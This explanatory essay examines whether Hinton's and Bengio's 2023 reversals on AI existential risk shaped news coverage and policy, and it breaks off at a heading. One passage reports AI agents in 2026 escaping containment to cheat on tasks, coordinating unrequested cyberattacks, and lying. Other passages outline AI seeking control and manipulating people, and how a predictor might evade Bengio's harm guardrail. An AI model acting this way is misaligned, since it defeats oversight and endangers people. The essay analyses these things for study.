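# How Prominent Scientists' Changes of Mind Affected AI Risk Policy

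## Which scientists changed position on AI risk, and how influence on policy can be tested

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped develop deep learning, the method behind almost all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). In the spring of 2023, both said publicly that they had underestimated how dangerous the technology could become. The dangers they had in mind included existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Newspapers and governments took up the same subject within weeks, and the two scientists may have been at least part of the reason. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few months before, and company chiefs and campaign groups were making announcements of their own, so timing alone can't show how much influence each had.

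In deep learning, a network of simple units learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Hinton began working on such networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Most of the field thought they were nonsense at the time, he recalled in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers. He helped introduce backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. In 2012 two of his students won ImageNet, a contest to recognise what photographs show, with almost half the error rate of the best rival systems. Google bought the company the three had started, and Hinton worked at Google for a decade.

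Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal, where he founded the research institute Mila. His work on attention, a way for a network to weigh the parts of its input against one another, led to the transformer networks used in chatbots. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who has not joined their warnings. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but that was a year and a half after he left Google, so the prize cannot account for any influence he had in 2023.

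### What they said before 2023

A public change of position is a scientist's announcement that they now hold a view they once rejected or did not take seriously. Bengio clearly fits this definition. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that nobody builds AI that way, and that he used to think "artificial stupidity" was a better name for the field. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. Two years later he told Ford that the runaway superintelligence scenario was "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", and that such fears might draw attention away from killer robots and biased data.

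Before 2023, he had also helped produce the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, and had spoken to a meeting of G7 ministers. Governments that consulted him after 2023 already knew him, so his access to them cannot simply count as a result of his change of position.

Hinton's earlier record is more mixed. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that, at a Royal Society meeting in London, he said true AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070" and expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. He also remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Ford asked him in 2018 when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person, Hinton guessed between 10 and 100 years. He added that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger existential threats than AI,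 and that people should worry about those.

Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. In 2023 he mainly revised his estimate of when they would have to try. That change was narrower than the headlines suggested, but it may be what matters for policy, because legislators can do little this year about a danger expected in 2070.

### The reasons they gave

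In the New York Times interview that announced his departure from Google, Hinton said he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*). He no longer believed this, and told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" (also quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Hinton changed the date because he had changed his view of the brain. He had spent his career assuming that computer models could approach the brain but never match it. Two days after the Times article, he explained at a conference why he now doubted this, and Brown reported the argument in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain but, by Hinton's estimate, knows a thousand times as much as a person, so its way of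 learning may be better than the brain's. Many copies of one model can also run on different computers and immediately share whatever any of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly, through language. Hinton then argued that if such systems can set their own subgoals, they will soon find that more control helps with nearly any goal, and they will be good at manipulating people to get it.

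The point about copies follows from how digital hardware works, and few would dispute it. The comparison of connections is weaker. A model reads far more text than a person could in a lifetime, so its wide knowledge may come more from the amount it reads than from a better way of learning. Hinton himself said only "maybe". His unease also grew the more he used ChatGPT, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, a profile from later in 2023.

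*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay by Bengio from the same year, begins his story in 2019, when he had read an advance copy of *Human Compatible*. In that book, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of a highly capable machine that doesn't behave as they intend. Bengio writes that he understood the argument but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI still seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were far less competent than people, and he continued his research.

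When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had argued in his own papers would need new ingredients. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent two years on a new training method that might close any remaining gap. For these reasons, he found "decades to centuries" hard to maintain and changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

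Bengio later gave a slightly different account in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that before ChatGPT he had fallen into motivated reasoning and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In his 2023 account he changed his mind mainly because of new evidence, while in the later one he gave up a comfortable belief that he might have dropped sooner. He may remember the change as neater than it was, and admitting self-deception suits a letter that urges others to examine their motives. Still, his interviews from 2016 and 2018 confirm his original position, and in both accounts ChatGPT prompted the change.

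### The sequence, November 2022 to May 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, publishes the pause letter. Bengio signs it and Hinton does not |
| 1 May 2023 | The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google |
| 4 May 2023 | The chiefs of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attend a meeting on AI at the White House |
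| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, publishes the extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio and Altman all sign |

The signers of the pause letter asked every laboratory to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Bengio told WNYC, a New York public radio station, that the signers had wanted to halt only work on the very powerful systems, not all AI research. About 1,400 technology leaders signed early on, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Brown's article put the total above 27,000, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

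Hinton said he had not signed the letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. He also had another reason to hesitate. At the conference in May, he said that stopping might be rational but that expecting it was naive, given the competition between companies and between countries. He said he had no simple solution to push and wished he had. The two men therefore asked for rather different things that spring. Bengio backed a specific measure lasting a set number of months, while Hinton mostly asked people to think hard about the problem. Hinton also told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it.

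Signatories of the one-sentence extinction statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no proposals, which probably made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign, since they were not promising to do anything. Signing was a large change of position for Hinton, who had told Ford five years earlier that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats than AI.

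### Others who changed, and some who had warned all along

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, also changed position in 2023. He had been a much-cited critic of earlier language models. In a podcast interview that summer, he compared his terror to that of an oncoming tsunami and said it was traumatic to watch his core beliefs about the world collapse. He had told a room of Google engineers years earlier that AI terrified him, so the change in 2023 was that he gave up his low opinion of what deep learning could do.

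Hofstadter's interview drew little notice until readers shared excerpts online and David Brooks wrote a New York Times column about it in July. Unlike Hinton, Hofstadter had no job at a technology company to resign from. A famous scientist's change of mind evidently doesn't always attract wide attention on its own, so other features of Hinton's announcement may help explain why it did.

Russell was among those who argued that AI posed an existential risk years before Hinton and Bengio accepted the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a bestselling book on the subject in 2014. In 2015 Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was already telling colleagues how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell (2016) then published an article titled *Yes, We Are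 Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

That makes them useful for comparison. If Russell's warnings drew as much notice in May 2023 as Hinton's did, Hinton's change of position added little, and the public was ready to listen to any expert. If Hinton's drew much more, one explanation is that his was a costly signal, a statement people believe because the speaker gives something up by making it. He gave up a senior post and cast doubt on his life's work. It is easy to exaggerate this sacrifice, since he was 75 and, as Brown reported, cited his age as one reason for leaving.

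### Bengio's partial return to optimism

Bengio's position changed again in 2026. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, an interview published in January, he told Goldman (2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier. His optimism had since risen "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. He conceded that few people who work on catastrophic AI risk share his confidence.

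The research concerns a design that he calls Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the formal case for its safety six months after the interview, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace the danger in current systems to training that first imitates human writing, including human drives, and then rewards answers for their effect on human evaluators. Both steps could produce goals that nobody specified. Their alternative is a Predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. It starts from a prior, $P_0$, takes in a dataset, $D_n$, and approximates the posterior $P_n = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with that prior would assign after seeing the data.

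Before training, a separate process rewrites the source texts so that claims are recorded as things a source said, not as facts. If a website states that a bridge is safe, the dataset records that the website said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is safe. Lies and ambitions in human writing become evidence to explain, which should make the Predictor less likely to copy them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates the odds of a specified harm if the system gives an answer and if it stays silent, and the system withholds the answer if giving it would raise the logarithm of the odds by more than a threshold, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = \log 10$, an answer could raise the odds of harm at most tenfold, for instance from one in a million to about one in 100,000.

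To get past this check, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many different questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors make up a tiny share of those training could produce. Since nothing in the training favours them, they prove that the chance of ending up with one is small under the stated assumptions. This result depends largely on the rarity of dangerous Predictors, which they support with arguments but not measurements. They list requirements for rewriting the texts but don't provide a finished algorithm. The proof doesn't cover misuse by people or mistakes caused by missing data, and somebody could still build an agent with the Predictor as a component.

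Bengio was still worried about the industry. In September he said humanity was "losing control" of AI, in AFP's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). That summer AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had coordinated cyberattacks that nobody asked for, and Bengio tried to explain why in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In his October letter he said he had never been more confident of a path to AI under human control, and he wanted companies to slow down because that path needed time. In November CBS News quoted him in the title of *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026). He is optimistic about what engineers could build, but he seems, if anything, more worried than in 2023 about what companies are building.

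### Separating the scientists' effect from everything else

Scientists' influence is hard to test mainly because ChatGPT contributed to almost every event in the table. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds after using it. A senator who tried it in January 2023 could have become alarmed for much the same reasons without having heard of Hinton, and might then have invited scientists to a hearing because they agreed with him. The record would look the same as if the scientists had influenced him.

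Campaign groups also make influence harder to attribute. They needed eminent names, and the scientists needed someone to draft a text, collect signatures and call reporters. It may be impossible to divide credit for the extinction statement's effect exactly between Hinton and the Center for AI Safety, because neither could have produced it alone. The company chiefs' signatures were newsworthy in their own right, since executives rarely warn that their own product might kill everyone.

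Any claim that a scientist influenced policy depends on what would have happened if the scientist had said nothing. Russell and Altman might plausibly have filled the same hearings and newspaper columns, perhaps a few weeks later. Or existential risk might have stayed roughly where it was in 2018, when leading researchers could dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody can observe either outcome, but some evidence bears on which is closer to the truth.

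Agenda setting is influence over which issues get attention, as distinct from what governments decide about them. If Hinton set the agenda, content analysis (the systematic coding and counting of themes, sources or frames in a body of texts) should find a jump in coverage of existential risk after 1 May. The jump should exceed the rise already under way since ChatGPT and be largest in articles that name him. The day after the Times interview, Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had also been sounding alarms, but that concerns from insiders were attracting particular attention. This is consistent with such a jump, but it is only an impression, and the article was itself part of the attention it described.

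Hinton's statements also allow a small natural comparison. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. In May, just after resigning, he said much the same. The difference in coverage would roughly measure how much attention the resignation added, though the pause letter drew most of its signatures between the two statements and could also have affected coverage.

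Framing is harder to attribute to any one person. It means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which affects what kind of problem the issue appears to be. AI can be framed as a labour question, a civil rights question or a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Scientists do some of this framing, and journalists do much of it for them. Bengio complained that a BBC headline described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he never said. Hinton objected to the suggestion in the Times that he had left Google in order to criticise it, and wrote that the company had acted very responsibly. Researchers can get around part of this problem with experiments that show randomly chosen readers the same warning and vary only the speaker, who might be a scientist who changed position, a long-standing critic or a company chief. Differences in the readers' answers then cannot come from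 ChatGPT or the week's news, though such an experiment cannot reproduce the effect of a month of headlines.

Process tracing is the better method for laws and official decisions. It tests a causal claim by following the documented steps between a supposed cause and its effect. Drafts, witness lists and staff recollections can show whether a provision existed before the scientist spoke and who asked for it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, so Hinton and Bengio could at most have affected its later amendments. A close match between a provision and a scientist's specific request is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because politicians often quote eminent people to support decisions they have already made. Hinton made few specific requests, so his influence will be hard to find in any statute, even if it was large. Bengio's should be easier to trace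 because he made more specific requests.

Scientists can also influence policy in an unwelcome way, by distorting it. Distortion is a gap between what policy addresses and either the views of the wider field or the full range of harms. Surveys of AI researchers can test for the first kind of gap, and comparing bills and budgets with the harms people already suffer can test for the second. The two tests can give different results, because legislators might follow the majority of researchers and still neglect discrimination or fraud if most researchers do. The criticism predates the events of 2023. Bengio made a similar point to Ford in 2018, when he feared that talk of superintelligence was crowding out problems that governments could act on immediately.

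The last test is durability, or whether an effect outlasts the publicity, in institutions, rules or law. Funding is one sign of durability. In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero $300 million, according to AFP. (Bengio's letter gives the figure as "more than $200 million"; the difference is probably between Canadian and US dollars.) A grant of that size three years after the pause letter is hard to attribute to the headlines of 2023. But it came within weeks of the alarm over the runaway agents and pays for a research programme aimed at a solution, so it may reflect Bengio's work since 2023 more than his change of mind. Three and a half years is also a short time to judge whether an effect lasts, compared with the much longer record left by the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the physicists who campaigned on nuclear weapons after 1945.

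## What studies of news coverage show

Mayalo (2024), in *Profile*, recalled Hinton's face on screens around the world "for a brief moment" in spring 2023, though few people outside AI research had heard of him before. *Fortune* compared his first week of warnings after leaving Google to Paul Revere's ride to warn American colonists that British troops were coming. But a scientist can receive wide coverage without changing how reporters write about his subject. If Hinton and Bengio changed how reporters framed AI, existential risk should have become a more common theme after 1 May 2023, even in articles that mention neither man.

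Researchers have coded tens of thousands of news articles about AI from these years. None of the researchers set out to measure the effect of the two scientists, so their studies provide mostly indirect evidence about it.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The abstract describes a tenfold rise in attention, but the monthly averages in the results rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the release to 842 after.

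The researchers used software to label "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences about AI. In linguistics, these are the standard situations that words call to mind. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a Warning frame, with a speaker and a topic. This is narrower than framing in the political sense, since warnings about email fraud and about extinction evoke the same frame. Warning frames tripled as a share of all frames between the two periods, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two annotators also read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period, and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones.

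Coverage did become more alarmed, but mostly about dangers other than those Hinton and Bengio described. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift first to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and then to vague or unspecified threats, whose share roughly doubled. The term "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a system that matches people across most tasks, appeared in about 1.9 per cent of articles in both halves. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings were about machines at or beyond that level. If reporters had taken them up, the figure would probably have risen, though a reporter can describe the danger without using the term.

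The dates are a bigger problem, because only the last month of the sample falls after Hinton's departure, and the extinction statement came out a day before the end. Ryazanov and colleagues compare the first half of the sample with the second, which combines that month with five in which Hinton was still at Google. The second half also includes the pause letter. They excluded paywalled sites, including The New York Times, which broke the story of his departure. They say their method can't establish causes, so Hinton may have contributed a lot to the tripling of warnings or almost nothing.

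Coverage was also rising well before May. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online news about ChatGPT picked up in January and February 2023, when BuzzFeed said it would use the chatbot to produce content and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine.

### Extinction in the news before 2023

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing both "existential risk" and a term for AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, and the number increased markedly from around 2017. She then narrowed the search to British newspapers, which left about 200, the first from 2007.

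The early warnings in these papers came from people other than Hinton and Bengio. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears from the start. In 2012 the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, helped set up a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Two years later Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Elon Musk's name appears often from 2015. Hinton doesn't appear until 2023. Nerlich calls him "a new player" and doesn't mention Bengio.

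Hinton and Bengio were therefore not the first famous scientists to tell British readers that AI could end humanity. Unlike most of the earlier group, they had built the technology. Hawking and Rees were cosmologists, Musk was an entrepreneur, and Russell was a computer scientist who had not developed the deep learning methods behind ChatGPT. Nerlich's heading for her section on 2023 mentions insiders who warn, which fits the Associated Press's impression in May 2023 that insiders were drawing particular attention. However, her survey is one person's reading of the coverage, with no coding scheme and no yearly counts for the British papers. Her search phrase would also miss an article that said only that AI might "wipe out humanity".

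*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a more systematic baseline for the United States. It covers 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, with high agreement. Slightly more than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only a few mentioned a threat to human existence. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, usually in criticism of unrealistic visions. Before ChatGPT's release, then, these papers mostly treated AI as an everyday technology with present benefits and drawbacks, and they stressed the benefits somewhat more often.

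That sample ends ten months before Hinton's resignation, so it can't show how he affected coverage, but it offers a clue about why resigning might have mattered. Vicsek and colleagues compared the tone of articles by the sources they cited. Of the articles that cited a current company employee, 30 per cent were mainly negative about AI, compared with 56 per cent of the 32 articles that cited a former one. (One such source was Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her.) Hinton became a former employee on 1 May 2023. However, the coders didn't record why a source appeared in an article, and a reporter who already plans a critical piece may seek out a former employee.

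The press in Canada, where both men worked, had been even less inclined to criticise. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), which assesses Canadian coverage, was published eleven days before the Times interview with Hinton. It is based on research reported in *Entraîner l'actualité*, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues. That research covers 2012 to 2021, when Bengio was already prominent and still regarded runaway AI as science fiction. The findings describe the press that the two scientists later had to persuade, and newer data would be needed to show whether they succeeded.

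### How much coverage existential risk received afterwards

Data from well after May 2023 come mainly from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which examines 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarise those effects and sort them into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

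| Type of harm | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six, but the ranking is less reliable than it looks. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against 1,060 effects that two of them had coded by hand, it scored 0.60 on a measure where 1 means no errors. They kept only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases. The sample also leans towards free websites, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading about three quarters of the articles they wanted.

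Existential risk's low rank isn't evidence against the scientists' influence, since a subject can grow tenfold and still come fifth. Allaham and colleagues pool all 34 months, so their figures don't measure change over that period. They do allow a rough comparison with the older American sample. Their 7.2 per cent amounts to about 1,180 articles, under 3 per cent of all the AI articles they gathered. At that rate, the older sample of 208 articles would include about six on existential risk, and Vicsek and colleagues did find "a few". The outlets and coding methods differ too much for this to prove anything, but it suggests that coverage of existential risk may have grown mainly because AI coverage as a whole grew, though a reader would still have come across the subject far more often.

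The results also depend on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, used a different scheme with a category for safety, failures and limitations. That category accounts for 20 per cent of American articles about harms, but it covers both weak chatbot guardrails and human extinction. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control under this heading, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that work badly. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of harm articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones. All these outlets could quote the same two scientists, so the difference probably comes from editors and their audiences.

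*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looked at who was making arguments about AI in Swedish newspapers. The researchers searched the opinion pages of leading papers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three academics divided the pieces between them and judged whether the core argument of each concerned short-term risk, long-term risk or no risk. They classed 31 as short-term and 11 as long-term, which included existential risk. Short-term pieces also increased more after ChatGPT's release.

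Computer scientists wrote none of the 11 pieces about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four, and the other academics who contributed included economists, philosophers and neuroscientists. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, none of them about long-term risk. Hinton and Bengio may have made it respectable for people in their field to raise existential risk, but nearly six months later Swedish computer scientists had not done so in the opinion pages. Bruinsma and colleagues describe one long-term piece, accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette, that appeared on 18 February 2023, before both the pause letter and Hinton's resignation. With only 11 long-term pieces, one persistent author can change the results, and opinion pieces are weak evidence of whom news reporters quoted.

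João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied recurring themes in news coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their analysis. In all three newspapers they found "open-ended technological inevitability", the assumption that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course uncertain. All three also often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

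In the British articles that Nerlich read, Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" years before the signatories of the extinction statement drew a nuclear comparison. Magalhães objects to the theme of inevitability because he thinks it serves the large technology companies, and he wishes journalists had given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Hinton fits the theme rather well, since he thought AI might kill everyone but also thought it naive to expect anyone to stop building it.

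### Why one scientist can appear everywhere

Reporters rely on a small number of AI researchers. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned each of 300 academics since 1980. These were the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The ten most-mentioned academics received 76.9 per cent of the mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States. More than half of the academics on each list had no mentions at all.

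Ryazanov and colleagues misreport this finding by attributing the 70 per cent share to the ten most *cited* scholars, who received only 7.5 per cent of mentions in Britain and 3.6 per cent in the United States. Ties to industry predicted press attention, but standing among fellow scientists did not. The percentages are shares of mentions within the two lists, not of all experts in the news. In an earlier British study from the same institute, academics of every kind made up about 17 per cent of sources, against 33 per cent for industry. The lists cover only Britain and the United States, so they leave out Hinton in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal.

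The interviews in the Reuters Institute study help explain how a single announcement could get so much coverage. Journalists short of time return to people who have given them usable quotes before. Some admitted to taking quotes from other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them. A researcher who has appeared in one article is therefore likely to appear in many more. This would have helped Hinton after the Times interview whether or not his argument was better than Russell's.

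Journalists who rely on a few experts might also have replaced one with another. Hinton may have taken space that would otherwise have gone to Russell or Bostrom, with no net gain in coverage of existential risk. Or he may have displaced critics like Gebru, who wanted attention on present harms, which would have changed the framing even if the number of expert quotes stayed the same. Monthly counts of who is quoted would show which happened. *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), a conference paper on five newspapers, reports a shift in the types of experts they use as sources, but the results are preliminary.

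### How to isolate the effect of Hinton's announcement

An interrupted time series compares what followed an event with what the earlier trend predicted. Let $Y_t$ be the percentage of AI articles on day $t$ that mention extinction or loss of control, and let $t_0$ be 1 May 2023. The usual model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before $t_0$ and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything the model leaves out. $\beta_0$ sets the starting level and $\beta_1$ is the trend that already existed. $\beta_2$ is the jump on 1 May, and $\beta_3$ is the change in trend afterwards. If the jump was large but $\beta_3$ was clearly negative, Hinton got a burst of attention that faded.

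Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share was 4 per cent in early March and rose by half a percentage point a week. After eight weeks the trend alone would bring it to 8 per cent, so if the actual figure in the first week of May was 11 per cent, the jump would be 3 points. Somebody who compared that week with the March and April average of about 6 per cent would get 5 points, and would attribute to Hinton 2 points that came from the existing trend. Counting articles instead of using a percentage would mislead in a similar way, because the total number of AI articles was rising so fast.

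The effect of the Times report is hard to isolate because other events happened so close to it. The White House meeting came three days later, and Altman's testimony and the extinction statement followed within the month. The pause letter had already changed the earlier trend in coverage, and Hinton's March interview with CBS News may have too. The first three days of May would give the cleanest estimate, but three days can't show a lasting change in framing.

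Researchers could address some of this with a comparison series, such as the share of articles about discrimination or lost jobs. The White House meeting should have raised coverage of those subjects too, while Hinton's warning should mainly have raised coverage of existential risk, so a gap that opened between the two series on 1 May would point to his warning as the cause. Researchers could also rerun the model without any article that names Hinton. If the jump vanished, that would mean reporters had covered his departure and then gone back to writing as before. Finally, they could rerun the model as if the event had happened on other dates and check whether it estimates equally large jumps.

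Bengio is harder to study this way because no date can be tied to him alone. He did not resign, and he signed the pause letter along with many other people.

No published study appears to have run this test on Hinton either, although several research teams have articles from both sides of 1 May.

| Study | Coverage after 1 May 2023 | How the findings are arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 1 month | Two halves, before and after ChatGPT |
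| Nerlich | 5 weeks | A narrative, year by year |
| University of Manchester | 5 months | Themes shared by the three papers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Nearly 6 months | Running totals for each type of risk |
| Allaham and colleagues | 18 months | By region and political leaning |

The 27-country collection looks the most promising because it covers 16 months before the event and 18 after. But its roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk average barely more than one a day, too few for a reliable daily percentage. A good test would need more outlets, especially paywalled newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues offer to share their data, so someone could at least do a quick first check of May 2023.

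### Whether reassurance gets as much coverage as alarm

Nobody seems to have measured whether headlines reflect scientists' more hopeful views, and the available examples point in different directions. In August 2025 Hinton suggested building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would protect people even after it became smarter than them. Storyboard18 covered this, one of his more hopeful ideas, under the headline *'Godfather of AI' says AI may lead to human extinction* (2025). But when Bengio grew more optimistic in January 2026, Fortune reported in its headline that he had found a fix.

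The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found news coverage of AI to be largely positive, with an economic slant. Much of the positive coverage comes from people with something to gain. In the American sample from before ChatGPT, 71 per cent of the articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion were mainly positive.

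This suggests a reason why reassuring changes of mind might get less coverage even if editors have no preference for alarming stories. A scientist who becomes more hopeful sounds much like the companies, which is less newsworthy than a scientist unexpectedly raising alarm about his own work, against his own interests. Alternatively, threatening stories may attract more readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* notes that Time magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023, and a reassuring cover seems much less likely.

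To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a scientist already famous for warnings who then became more hopeful, since that change would also be surprising. Bengio comes close, and in 2026 he expressed both confidence in a technical solution and fears about the companies. Researchers could count the articles reporting each message as a share of all AI coverage that month. His fears would get somewhat more coverage anyway, because he repeated them in the autumn, after AI agents had caused real incidents. If the gap were still large after allowing for that, legislators who follow Bengio through the news would know about his fears but little about what he thinks could be done.

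## Whether a change of mind persuades the public: experiments and polls

In 2023, a large audience learned from news coverage that Hinton had changed his mind about AI, but this could affect public opinion only if people believed him. People often discount a warning when they suspect that the speaker gains something by giving it. They are less suspicious when the speaker gives something up to make the warning, because someone who doesn't mean it has little reason to make that sacrifice.

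Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the idea precise. Let $B$ mean that a speaker believes the danger is serious, and $W$ that he warns about it in public. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid W)}{P(\text{not } B \mid W)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(W \mid B)}{P(W \mid \text{not } B)}$$

The left side is the odds that he means the warning after he has given it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts at even odds. If people lose nothing by warning, perhaps 60 per cent of believers would do it, and 30 per cent of non-believers would do it for the publicity, so the odds rise to 2 to 1. If they must give up a senior job to warn, those figures might fall to 20 and 2 per cent, and the odds rise to 10 to 1. This calculation covers only sincerity. Hinton could give up his job, be sincere and still be wrong about AI, so a listener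 also needs some reason to trust his judgement.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, describe several older experiments on speakers who act against their own interests. In 1973 Dutton found that "maverick" speakers, who had abandoned a comfortable position, won more trust and changed more opinions than speakers who repeated their organisation's line. His title refers to "abandoning a career", which is close to what Hinton did. Two years later Levine and Valle found that audiences preferred a reformed alcoholic to a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against alcohol. Politicians who damage their own party also gain credibility, often with listeners on both sides.

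But a change of mind might persuade people even if it does nothing for the speaker's credibility. To explain why he dropped a view, a speaker has to state it and then rebut it. As a result, listeners may examine his arguments more closely and find them stronger. Psychologists have generally found that attitudes last longer when people form them by weighing arguments than when they trust the speaker.

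### The Lynas experiment

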